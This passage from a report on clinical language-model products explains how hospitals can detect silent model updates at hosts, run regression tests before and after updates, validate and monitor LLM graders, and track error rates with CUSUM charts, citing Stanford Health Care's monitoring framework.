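The first two prices cover one answer per prompt each hour, so a comparison based on ten new answers needs ten hours of sampling. B3IT's price covers a complete check every hour. DailyBench, which ran a set of standard questions on five hosted models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

In the 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues compared the first two methods on deliberately altered copies of five models. The AUROC, here the chance that a test statistic from an altered model exceeds one from an unaltered model, was 0.92 for log probability tracking and 0.67 for model equality testing. When the researchers deleted weights at random or by size, log probability tracking could detect the loss of one weight in a thousand, while model equality testing became reliable only once half the weights were gone.

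In the 2026 paper, B3IT detected changes almost as well as log probability tracking, with an AUROC of about 0.9 overall and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. Model equality testing improved at temperature 0, but reaching an AUROC of 0.88 cost $67 a year. All the altered models had at most nine billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the largest hosted models.

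The tests were much less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of added weights. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step did. A LoRA update can therefore go unnoticed for longer, although its effect on the answers is presumably also small at first.

### Hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints

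Log probability tracking was cheap enough to try on a large scale. For more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers, and collected over 1.7 million replies. An endpoint is one model offered by one host. Some providers train their own models, while others host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The researchers could not know when a change had happened, so they set a strict rule. Each hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them, so that each group covered a full day and evened out busy and quiet hours. They recorded a suspected change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The second condition prevented alarms on endpoints whose log probabilities always fluctuate widely.

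| Provider | Endpoints | Years of tracking, all endpoints together | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, which affected 29 endpoints, 34 involved open-weight models, so hosts evidently don't always keep serving published weights in the same way. The imbalance partly reflects which endpoints the researchers tracked, but the rate of suspected changes also differed between providers. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three in 11.3 years of tracking, or about one every four years, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about one a year.

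Azure matters most to hospitals because Microsoft's clinical products run on it. The researchers found two suspected changes on Azure, one of them to GPT-4o, but detected none in the GPT-4o snapshot they tracked at OpenAI. Four endpoints are too few to say whether Azure changes its models more often than OpenAI, but the results suggest that customers should test the host their product uses.

The true number of changes could be higher or lower than 37, because a rule this strict will miss small updates and nobody has confirmed the ones it flagged. In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

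In a smaller trial of B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days in early 2026 and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. Together AI disclosed the switch, so it wasn't a silent update. But a customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name while receiving answers from another model.

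### Detectable changes and harmful ones

These methods detect a change but don't identify it or show whether it matters. For example, one suspected change at the host Chutes altered the tokens' text but not their probabilities, so Chutes had probably made a superficial change to how it turns the model's output into text.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, using Meta's published weights rather than saved answers as the reference. Eleven endpoints failed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also checked how many programming problems each version solved, which gave them the data to compare detection with accuracy.

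| Llama 3.1 8B | Failed the test on these problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's weights, full precision | Reference | 67% |
| Meta's weights, half precision | Reference | 39% |
| Azure | No | 72% |
| Fireworks | Yes | 68% |
| Amazon | Yes | 52% |
| Groq | Yes | 26% |
| Perplexity | Yes | 6% |

Fireworks' version failed the test but solved as many problems as the original, while Perplexity's solved almost none. Across all the versions compared, larger statistical distances were moderately associated with larger differences in accuracy (R² = 0.39), but accuracy could rise or fall. Gao and colleagues suggest using the distance to decide when people should review the answers.

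Passing the test doesn't guarantee quality either. Because the audit accepted both full and half precision, a host that switched from full to half would have passed, even though the model solved far fewer problems at half precision. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the prompts tested and doesn't certify that the host is serving the right model.

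Changes that affect only some requests are particularly hard to detect. At their peak, Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *API-TAIL* (2026) measured how well several tests detect a host that secretly sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. Honest hosts also differ in temperature and other settings, so each test's alarm threshold was first set high enough to tolerate those differences. With 200 requests, model equality testing never detected the substitution. This version of the test used only two answers per prompt, but a separate check with ten answers per prompt did no better, even when the host replaced a quarter of the answers.

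A customer who compares an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones can use a lower alarm threshold, since an honest host's settings should be the same both times. But nine out of ten answers would still come from the original model. *API-TAIL* proposes scoring each answer by how unlikely the original model was to produce it. With 200 requests, this method detected the main substitutes 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of request. The method requires the original weights, so customers can't use it on closed models such as GPT-4o.

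### Why many hospitals can't run these tests themselves

Log probability tracking worked on only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts. Providers can also add restrictions that make the test more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, although the test is designed to request only one.

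B3IT has wider coverage, with usable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints tested. It doesn't work where the host hides the model's reasoning and the customer can't see the first token. Coverage also depends on the host. The researchers found tied prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service, but none in about 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon's. A host could conceal updates by recognizing B3IT's unusual requests and returning stored replies, though it would risk its reputation if customers found out.

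A hospital that calls a hosted model directly, as the London team did to write discharge summaries with GPT-4, could run some of these tests. Most hospitals that buy a finished product can't, because a note-writing tool, for example, doesn't let the clinician send the letter "x", set the temperature to 0 or see a log probability. The vendor can do all three, so a hospital could ask it to run the tests and share any alarms.

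Even then, tests of the model alone would miss changes in the rest of the product, as they would have missed the Claude Code changes of April 2026. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third. Tests of the model through xAI's API might have found nothing wrong, because the altered prompts were in the version on X. The vendor of a clinical product could similarly edit its prompt so that notes no longer mention medication doses, and tests of the model alone would not detect the change.

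Model equality testing is the only one of the three methods that a hospital could apply to the whole product, since it needs only text. Staff could play 25 invented visits through a note-writing tool ten times each, save the 250 notes, and repeat this after a suspected update. The result would reflect the vendor's prompts and filters as well as the model, and nobody would have to decide beforehand what a correct note looks like. But each round would take many hours if the tool accepts only live audio, and notes much longer than the 50 to 250 tokens that Gao and colleagues used would probably weaken the test. If the test detected a change, clinicians would still have to read the notes to find out whether they had become worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) makes the related point that model providers can't anticipate in their own evaluations what each application needs from the model.

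## Testing a clinical language-model product before and after an update

A regression test runs the same cases through the old and new versions of a product and compares the results case by case. It can show whether the product's performance has declined, whereas change detection tests can show only that a hosted model now answers differently. Because the cases are fixed, data drift can't explain a difference in results.

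Suppose a hospital uses a tool that listens to visits and drafts the notes. If the vendor offers early access to a new version, the hospital can test it before clinicians start using it. To be ready for a silent update, the hospital should run the test when it first installs the tool and save the resulting notes.

### Choosing the cases

The hospital needs recordings that it can play through the whole product, and it can use acted visits instead of real patients' recordings. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial note-writing tools on the same 142 consultations, most of them acted or scripted. They replayed the audio to two tools and sent transcripts to the third.

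Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified error, and the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. In another consultation, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies. The note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

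The test should include more of these dangerous cases than ordinary visits would supply. It should also include telephone visits, since two of the tools documented physical examinations that nobody could have done by phone. The dangerous cases are different for a tool that summarizes charts. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that changed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from "moderate" to "severe".

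*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that tests include failures users have seen, though not all of these will recur on demand. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) started with 7,010 mistakes and reproduced 3,390 of them. Medical experts confirmed 211 distinct mistakes as a benchmark.

The hospital should keep its test cases private, because a model trained on them could do well by remembering the answers. For this reason, *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), which tested language models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, published only 30 of them. A vendor needs examples to fix a fault, so the hospital can send it similar cases and keep the originals private.

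Test cases also go out of date. Epstein had to correct one answer, on acute rheumatic fever, because it didn't match the current guideline. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for managing deployed language models, recommends testing every update on a fresh set of cases as well as the fixed one.

### Writing the scoring rules

A clinician's own note is a poor answer key. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the visit transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The researchers built their answer key from the transcripts instead. A hospital can do the same by using each transcript to list the facts the note must contain and marking those whose loss or alteration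 could harm the patient.

Graders also need a written definition of harm. When two language models rated the severity of missing details without one, they agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With written rules, two graders reached 0.66, although they were a different pair of models rating different details.

The strictness of the review can affect the measured error rate more than the product does. In *One note in three*, a model reviewed 1,295 possible errors under two sets of instructions. It confirmed 9.3% when told to reject any error it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to apply the standard of an informal review before signing. If a hospital's reviewers changed their standard that much between two rounds of review, they would measure a large change in quality even if the notes were identical.

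The hospital can avoid this by mixing old and new notes in random order and having the same clinicians score them without knowing which version produced each one. This is possible only if the hospital has saved the old notes, not just their scores. Reading and scoring also take time, about ten minutes per chart summary for the physicians in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). At that rate, scoring both versions' notes for 400 cases would take about 133 hours.

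### Saving outputs and repeating runs

For each case, the hospital should save the recording, the note, the date, the settings and the version identifier, if one is available. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three tools, and their notes came from two periods about six weeks apart, so a silent update could have occurred in between.

One run per version isn't enough. If a tool gets a case right 80% of the time, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that it will be right in the first run and wrong in the second even without an update. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the text can vary even at a temperature of 0.

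The hospital should run the old version at least twice on the same cases and count how many results change between runs. If 25 of 400 cases change between two runs of the old version, 32 changes after an update would be little more than usual. Repeated runs also help with individual cases. If the old version got a case right five times out of five and the new one gets it right once out of five, the product has probably become worse at that case.

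### Newly wrong cases

Suppose the hospital tests 400 cases, and the old version gets 360 right and the new one 364.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 346 | 14 | 360 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 364 | 36 | 400 |

Accuracy rose from 90% to 91%, but the new version got 14 cases wrong (3.5% of the total) that the old version had got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls these cases negative flips and measures them as a share of the cases the old version got right, which here is 14 of 360, or 3.9%.

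McNemar's test checks whether overall accuracy has changed, using only the 32 cases whose result changed. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of these cases would be as likely to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 18 would then be about 0.6, so the test gives no evidence that overall accuracy has changed.

Pairing the cases gives the one-point difference a standard error of 1.4 percentage points (√32 ÷ 400). Treating the two sets of results as unrelated samples would raise it to about 2.1. Kübler and colleagues used paired tests on large sets of general questions and could detect a drop in accuracy as small as 0.3 percentage points.

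A high p-value doesn't mean the update is safe, because the test counts every case equally. Suppose 80 of the 400 cases involve drug doses, and these include 11 of the 14 newly wrong cases but only one of the 18 newly right ones.

| | Old version right | New version right | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses (80 cases) | 74 (93%) | 64 (80%) | 11 | 1 |
| Everything else (320 cases) | 286 (89%) | 300 (94%) | 3 | 17 |

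McNemar's test on the dose cases alone gives p = 0.006. The new version is better at most tasks but clearly worse at dosing, where errors are most likely to injure someone.

The hospital must choose the categories before it sees the results. If staff searched through 20 categories afterwards, they could expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. With five planned categories, they could use a cutoff of 0.01 for each, and the dose result would still fall below it. Clinicians should read all 14 newly wrong notes whatever the p-values are, because a tenfold overdose that recurs whenever staff replay the visit is a fault even without a statistically significant result.

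A hospital would have less testing to do if it could predict which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu tried this on open-weight models with signals such as the model's confidence and the change in its probabilities. No signal worked best for every task or every update, and the newly wrong cases weren't simply the ones that were hard for the old model. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping cases that are unlikely to change, which let them cut one large benchmark by almost half. A hospital should be more cautious about dropping cases, because an update that breaks an easy and common case could affect many patients.

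### How many cases a rare error requires

A test of 400 ordinary visits is too small to rule out rare errors. Even if clinicians found no serious errors in 400 notes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75% (3 ÷ 400).

Suppose an update doubles the rate of serious errors from 0.5% to 1%. The usual formula for the number of independent cases per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

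The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.01, n is 7.84 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700 notes per version. At ten minutes per note, scoring all 9,400 would take nearly 1,600 hours. Running one case ten times doesn't count as ten cases, since the runs tend to share the same errors.

Testing both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, by an amount that depends on how much their errors overlap. If the new version repeated four in five of the old version's serious errors, about 2,200 cases would be enough.

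Oversampling dangerous cases can help more. Suppose clinicians change a dose in one visit out of ten, and every serious error occurs in those visits. If the error rate in those visits rises from 5% to 10%, the formula gives about 430 cases per version. The hospital can then divide the rates by ten to estimate the effect across all visits. This works only if the errors occur where the hospital expects, so the test should still include some ordinary visits.

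### Release checkpoints

The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. Epstein planned a pass mark of 90%, then raised it to 95% after early results were known, arguing that one error in ten was too many for rules about prescriptions and vaccines. That argument is reasonable, but a hospital might change its pass mark at that stage to favor a product it already liked. The change makes no difference in Epstein's latest release, because the best model's score of 92.7% (95% confidence interval 87.1% to 96.0%) is too imprecise to show whether it meets either mark.

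Abbas and colleagues would set a separate limit for each kind of severe error, so that gains elsewhere can't offset those errors. *Test Before You Deploy* turns a similar idea into a release checkpoint that combines written requirements, tests grouped by risk with a separate result for each group, and a gate that blocks an update for review if any group falls short. In the paper's example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, always produce correctly formatted data and never produce a security violation.

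The researchers tried this on seven Claude models, running each of 25 programming prompts three to five times. The prompts covered authentication, data validation and structured output. Authentication and database functions stayed stable across versions, but formatting changed. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra data, which could stop other software from reading it.

A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected a silent change at the host, but random variation could also explain the failure, since other answers varied between runs. The small, manual trial included no clinical tasks. The researchers set their thresholds by intuition and say nobody yet knows how to tell whether such a test covers enough of a product's behavior.

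For the note-writing tool, a hospital might adopt rules like these.

| Category | Block the update if |
|---|---|
| Drug doses and allergies | Clinicians confirm a newly wrong case that recurs in at least three of five runs |
| Other facts that affect treatment | Newly wrong cases outnumber newly right ones, with p below 0.01 |
| Missing or unreadable notes | Any case that used to produce a note no longer does |
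| Wording and length | Never, but tell clinicians what has changed |

The update in the worked example would fail the first rule if any of the 11 dose errors recurred. If the vendor had already installed the update, the hospital could warn clinicians to check every dose, or stop using the tool until the vendor fixed the problem.

The *Risk-based test framework* calls for rerunning the test whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or a large part of the reference documents changes. FDA's 2026 discussion paper raises the related idea of re-benchmarking. A hospital often can't see such changes, so it should also run the test on a regular schedule.

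### Clinical cases run through successive versions

Several studies have run the same clinical cases through successive language models. Most compare versions with different names, so they measure the effects of announced updates, and they usually test the model outside a vendor's product.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* had two OpenAI models summarize the same 100 emergency notes, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports the error rates. The radiology results come from *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology*, which used Japanese board-certification questions. *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models* measured how often two versions of ChatGPT matched the reference decision for patients with abnormal cervical findings.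 The Australian results come from Epstein.

| Task | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency summaries with no errors | GPT-3.5-turbo: 10% | GPT-4: 33% |
| Emergency summaries with invented content | GPT-3.5-turbo: 64% | GPT-4: 42% |
| Emergency summaries with a relevant omission | GPT-3.5-turbo: 50% | GPT-4: 47% |
| Oral radiology questions answered correctly | GPT-4: 67.8% | GPT-5: 76.5% |
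| Correct decisions, all cervical cases | ChatGPT-4o: 70% | ChatGPT-5: 65% |
| Correct decisions, cervical cancer | ChatGPT-4o: 71% | ChatGPT-5: 43% |
| Australian rules answered correctly | Claude Fable 5: 82.2% | Claude Fable 5.1: 83.9% |
| Australian rules answered correctly | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 63.2% | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813: 69.3% |
| Australian rules answered correctly | Qwen 3.7 Max: 64.7% | Qwen 3.8 Max: 57.4% |
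| Australian rules answered correctly | Kimi K2.6: 61.8% | Kimi K3: 78.1% |

Newer versions usually did better, but not on every measure. GPT-4 invented much less information than GPT-3.5-turbo but left out relevant information almost as often. The large drop for cervical cancer amounts to two more wrong decisions, since the percentages imply only 23 cases in all, seven of them with cancer. The confidence intervals for the two Qwen models overlap, so the decline between them could also be chance.

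A product that passes declined questions to a clinician would gain less from the Kimi update than the rise in accuracy suggests. The older model declined to answer 14.7% of the questions and the newer one 1.5%, so the share of wrong answers given without any admission of doubt fell only from 23.5% to 20.4%. In products that look up the rules, the difference between versions might also be smaller than in Epstein's figures, because 86% of the failures he classified across all 28 models disappeared when he supplied the relevant rule.

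A new version of a model isn't always strong on the same topics as the old one. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found that two successive versions of ChatGPT did well on largely the same topics, but found almost no such relationship between two versions of Google's Gemini. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later releases scored higher on average, but that scores differed greatly between models released in the same period. It warns against using release date as a guide to clinical performance.

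Other studies later retested a model with the same name, which is closer to a hospital's position after a silent update. Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026), in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, gave "GPT-4" 191 UK medical licensing questions in June 2023 and again in December 2024. When the questions included answer options, its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7% (p = 0.027). These figures are consistent with an exact McNemar test in which 16 answers changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong.

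Without answer options, the score rose from 68.1% to 81.7%. Baskaran and colleagues report p = 1.00 for this comparison, which can't be right, because a gain of 26 correct answers would give a p-value of at most about 0.01 no matter which individual answers changed. OpenAI may have updated the model without saying so, but the questions were public and web browsing was on, so the model could also have found or learned the answers. The researchers asked each question only once in each format, so they couldn't measure random variation.

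*Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* asked ChatGPT-4 the same 51 yes-or-no questions three times. The model got 47 right at first, 46 after 15 days (two newly wrong and one newly right) and 50 after 180 days. On multiple-choice questions, its score was highest at 15 days and below the starting level by day 180. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Gemini changed its answers to seven of 12 scenarios over 11 months, Copilot to five and ChatGPT to four, some for the better and some for the worse.

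*Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* reports a larger gain. GPT-4o's average score for cancer treatment recommendations rose from 0.50 in August 2024 to 0.88 a year later, but the test used only four cases, each run three times.

Overall scores can also move in opposite directions. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same X-rays a month apart. Its accuracy rose, but its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell by more than 13 points. It changed its decision on about one X-ray in ten. None of these studies can establish how much of the change came from an update.

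### Language models as graders

Because clinicians' time is expensive, many developers have a second language model score the outputs. For a visit note, this grader receives the transcript, the note and the scoring rules, and reports any errors it finds. The hospital must first check the grader's results against those of its own clinicians on the same notes.

That check needs an agreement figure for each criterion, not only an overall one. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions, recommends checking each criterion separately because a grader that is reliable on facts may be unreliable on safety. It cites one study that found high agreement between graders and people on clinical summaries, and another in which the best of five graders matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria.

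Planted errors offer another check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight grader designs on 500 pairs of notes made to differ by one known error. It measured how often the grader gave the flawed note the lower score, with 0.5 being chance. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered text, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The researchers suggest this is because a missing fact leaves the grader no text to point to.

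That weakness matters for regression tests, because such a grader might not flag an update that shortened notes by dropping facts. Rewording the instructions or taking several votes didn't solve the problem, but listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one helped. The most sensitive method of this kind caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 6.2% of good notes. Omissions were especially hard to catch when the fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. A hospital has an advantage here, because clinicians have already listed the facts each test note must contain.

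Adding more votes from the same model rarely helps with other errors either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that going from one vote to five raised a small grader's accuracy on a general test only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the votes shared the same mistakes.

### When the grader is updated

A grader is usually a hosted model too, so updates to it can change the scores even when the clinical product stays the same. The effect is hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that score essays. Agreement with human scores rose in two and fell in two, and the change was unclear in the fifth. Claude Sonnet's agreement rose from version 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6.

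An update can also make a model used as a grader misjudge cases it previously judged correctly. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which used models to judge search results, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgments wrong that Llama 3 had got right.

An update can leave a grader useless without any obvious fault. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. After one update, a Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. The model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong.

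The hospital can detect such changes by having the current grader regularly rescore an anchor set, a group of saved notes that clinicians have already scored. The notes and the clinicians' scores are fixed, so if the grader's scores drift from the clinicians' scores, the grader has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this method on general text, using a statistical test designed for continuous checking, and correctly identified a change of grader version in all 60 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on recent scores after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

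Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 gradings of anchor cases before using a new grader. If its scores are only higher or lower than the old grader's, the hospital can adjust the scale. If it ranks the notes differently, adjusting the scale won't fix that, and the hospital should have the new grader rescore the saved notes from the product's old version along with the new ones. If nearly every note gets the same score, the hospital should reject the grader, because its scores wouldn't show whether an update was good or bad.

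## Stanford Health Care: monitoring AI in daily use

Staff have no reason to run a regression test after an update they don't know about, so hospitals also need checks that run during ordinary care. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework in use at Stanford Health Care, an academic health system in California. Each AI system has a monitoring plan that specifies the measures, when staff review them, who must act if they change, and what that person should do.

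The framework has three parts: system integrity (whether the software runs), performance (whether its output is right) and impact (whether clinicians and patients benefit). Many of the examples come from ChatEHR, which Stanford built to run hosted language models on patients' records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatEHR has seven automations and a chat window for clinicians. Each automation does one fixed task on many records. One looks for inpatients who might benefit from hospice care, another for surgical patients whom an internist should help look after, and a third for infected surgical wounds.

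| | System integrity | Performance | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff measure | Failed requests, response time, tokens used | Clinicians' agreement with the output, accuracy on saved cases | Whether staff act on the output, time saved, cost |
| When | On every job | As clinicians respond; on saved cases after a known model change | At scheduled reviews |
| Who responds | Data and operations engineers | Data scientists and informaticists | Business analysts and the tool's owner |
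| Possible action | Find and repair the fault | Keep, update or replace the model | Change the workflow, expand use or retire the tool |

The staff roles come from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of the paper by Keyes and colleagues, which mentions monthly, quarterly and yearly reviews.

Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice tool's suggestions and 77.9% of those for surgical patients. The target agreement rate for the wound infection tool is only 10%, because Stanford designed it to catch nearly every infection, even if that meant many false alarms. When Stanford measured impact, it found that 20% of the patients clinicians had confirmed as suitable for hospice were referred to it, and that the internists saw 50% of the confirmed surgical patients.

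According to OwnYourAI, Stanford expanded the hospice tool after reviewing all three parts. A model that predicts peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) fell short on follow-up measures, so staff changed the workflow and more patients got a diagnostic work-up. Censinet's *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a vendor's guide, adds that clinicians can mark a hospice suggestion "Not relevant", and that Stanford adjusts or retires the tool if too many do.

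The agreement figures cover only patients the tools flagged. If an update made the hospice tool flag only the most obvious cases, agreement would rise, but the tool would miss more of the suitable patients.

### Would these checks catch a vendor's update?

Stanford reruns an automation's saved cases whenever the underlying language model is updated or withdrawn. That should work well for an announced update, but a silent one would not trigger the test. The integrity checks would catch a silent update that made requests fail or sharply changed the number of tokens used, but not one that left allergies out of a summary. Clinicians might eventually notice the missing allergies and report them in their feedback. Since the saved cases already exist, Stanford could detect many such updates sooner by also running the cases on a fixed schedule.

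Another check at Stanford helps staff find the cause of a change in performance. They periodically re-extract the records of some test patients and compare them with the saved copies. If the two differ, something has changed in the record system or in how the data reach the model. Rerunning the model on the saved copies tests the model itself, because the inputs stay the same.

ChatEHR chooses a model partly by the length of the record, which could complicate monitoring. If records grew longer, more requests could go to a different model, even though no model had changed and nobody had edited the routing rule. To notice this shift, Stanford would need to log which model answered each request.

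Shah and colleagues report no silent update, and their figures for the chat window could not separate the effect of one from other changes. In the July 2025 pilot, each summary contained an average of 2.49 statements that the patient's record did not support. From September to December the average was 2.33, made up of 0.73 invented statements and 1.60 that contradicted the record. By then ChatEHR had many more users, who may have asked for different things. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a hosted model that could also have changed.

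Stanford has less control over tools it buys. Stanford University (2026) reports that the health system switched off its own discharge-summary tool in April 2026, ahead of a similar one from its records vendor. Stanford may have to rely on the vendor to tell it when the new tool's model changes.

### Adding up evidence with a CUSUM chart

Suppose clinicians review 50 of a tool's notes each week and normally find serious errors in 2% of them, or one note a week. If an update doubles the error rate, they will find two such notes a week on average. But they will also find two or more in about one normal week in four, so an alarm set at two would go off about once a month even if the tool hadn't changed.

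A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart solves this by carrying evidence over from week to week. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends such charts, which hospitals and factories already use for quality control. The British trial of chest X-ray monitoring kept a similar running total.

After each reviewed note, the hospital updates a total S:

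S_new = max(0, S_old + w)

The weight w compares how likely the result is at the raised error rate (4%) and at the normal one (2%). For a note with an error, w = ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) = 0.693. For a clean note, w = ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) = −0.021. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of mostly clean notes can't hide a later decline. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, here 4.

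One error raises the total by about as much as 34 clean notes lower it. At the normal rate, errors come about 50 notes apart, so the total usually returns to zero between them. At the doubled rate, they come about 25 notes apart, and most arrive before clean notes have offset the previous error. The total then rises by an average of 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079 per note and reaches 4 after about 500 notes.

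That takes ten weeks at 50 reviewed notes a week, or one week at 500. If the tool writes 1,000 notes a week, about 200 additional errors get through before the alarm on the slower schedule, and about 20 on the faster one. But reviewing 500 notes a week at ten minutes each would occupy two full-time clinicians.

The hospital can also get an earlier alarm by lowering the limit, but it will then get more false ones.

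| Limit | Notes until the alarm, once errors double | Notes between false alarms, if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 380 | 3,100 |
| 4 | 500 | 9,200 |
| 5 | 630 | 26,000 |

All of these figures are averages. The delays come from dividing the limit by 0.0079, and the true average delays are 15% to 25% shorter because the total can't go below zero. At a limit of 4 and 50 notes a week, one chart would give a false alarm about every three and a half years. Ten charts, one per tool, would together give one about every four months, which a small team could probably handle. At a limit of 3, the ten charts would give one about every six weeks.

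The chart also depends on an accurate estimate of the normal error rate. A hospital that found ten errors in its first 500 notes would estimate 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 3.6%. With these weights, the total tends to rise whenever the error rate is above 2.9%. If the true rate had been 3% all along, the chart would keep raising alarms even though performance had not declined.

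After an alarm, the hospital can estimate from the chart when the change began, which was probably around the time the total was last at zero. The alarm doesn't identify the cause, so the hospital can compare that date with release notes and its own records of new clinics or equipment, then rerun its fixed cases.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen. They want the performance test to require as few confirmed diagnoses as possible.

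### Signals that arrive before outcomes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists signals that hospitals can watch before outcomes are known. They include alert rates, clusters of overrides (when clinicians reject the software's advice), processing times and calls to the IT department. It suggests reviewing them weekly or monthly, and again after an incident or a system update. All are easy to collect, but each can suggest a problem that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

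| Signal | Why it may change without a decline | Why it may miss a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Alert rate | More ill patients arrive | New false alarms offset missed cases |
| Overrides | Busy staff dismiss more alerts | Staff accept wrong advice |
| Edits to draft notes | New staff prefer a different style | Staff read less carefully, or don't notice that a fact is missing |
| Ratings by users | Users change how they phrase requests | Few users give ratings |
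| Response time | Records get longer | A worse model may be just as fast |

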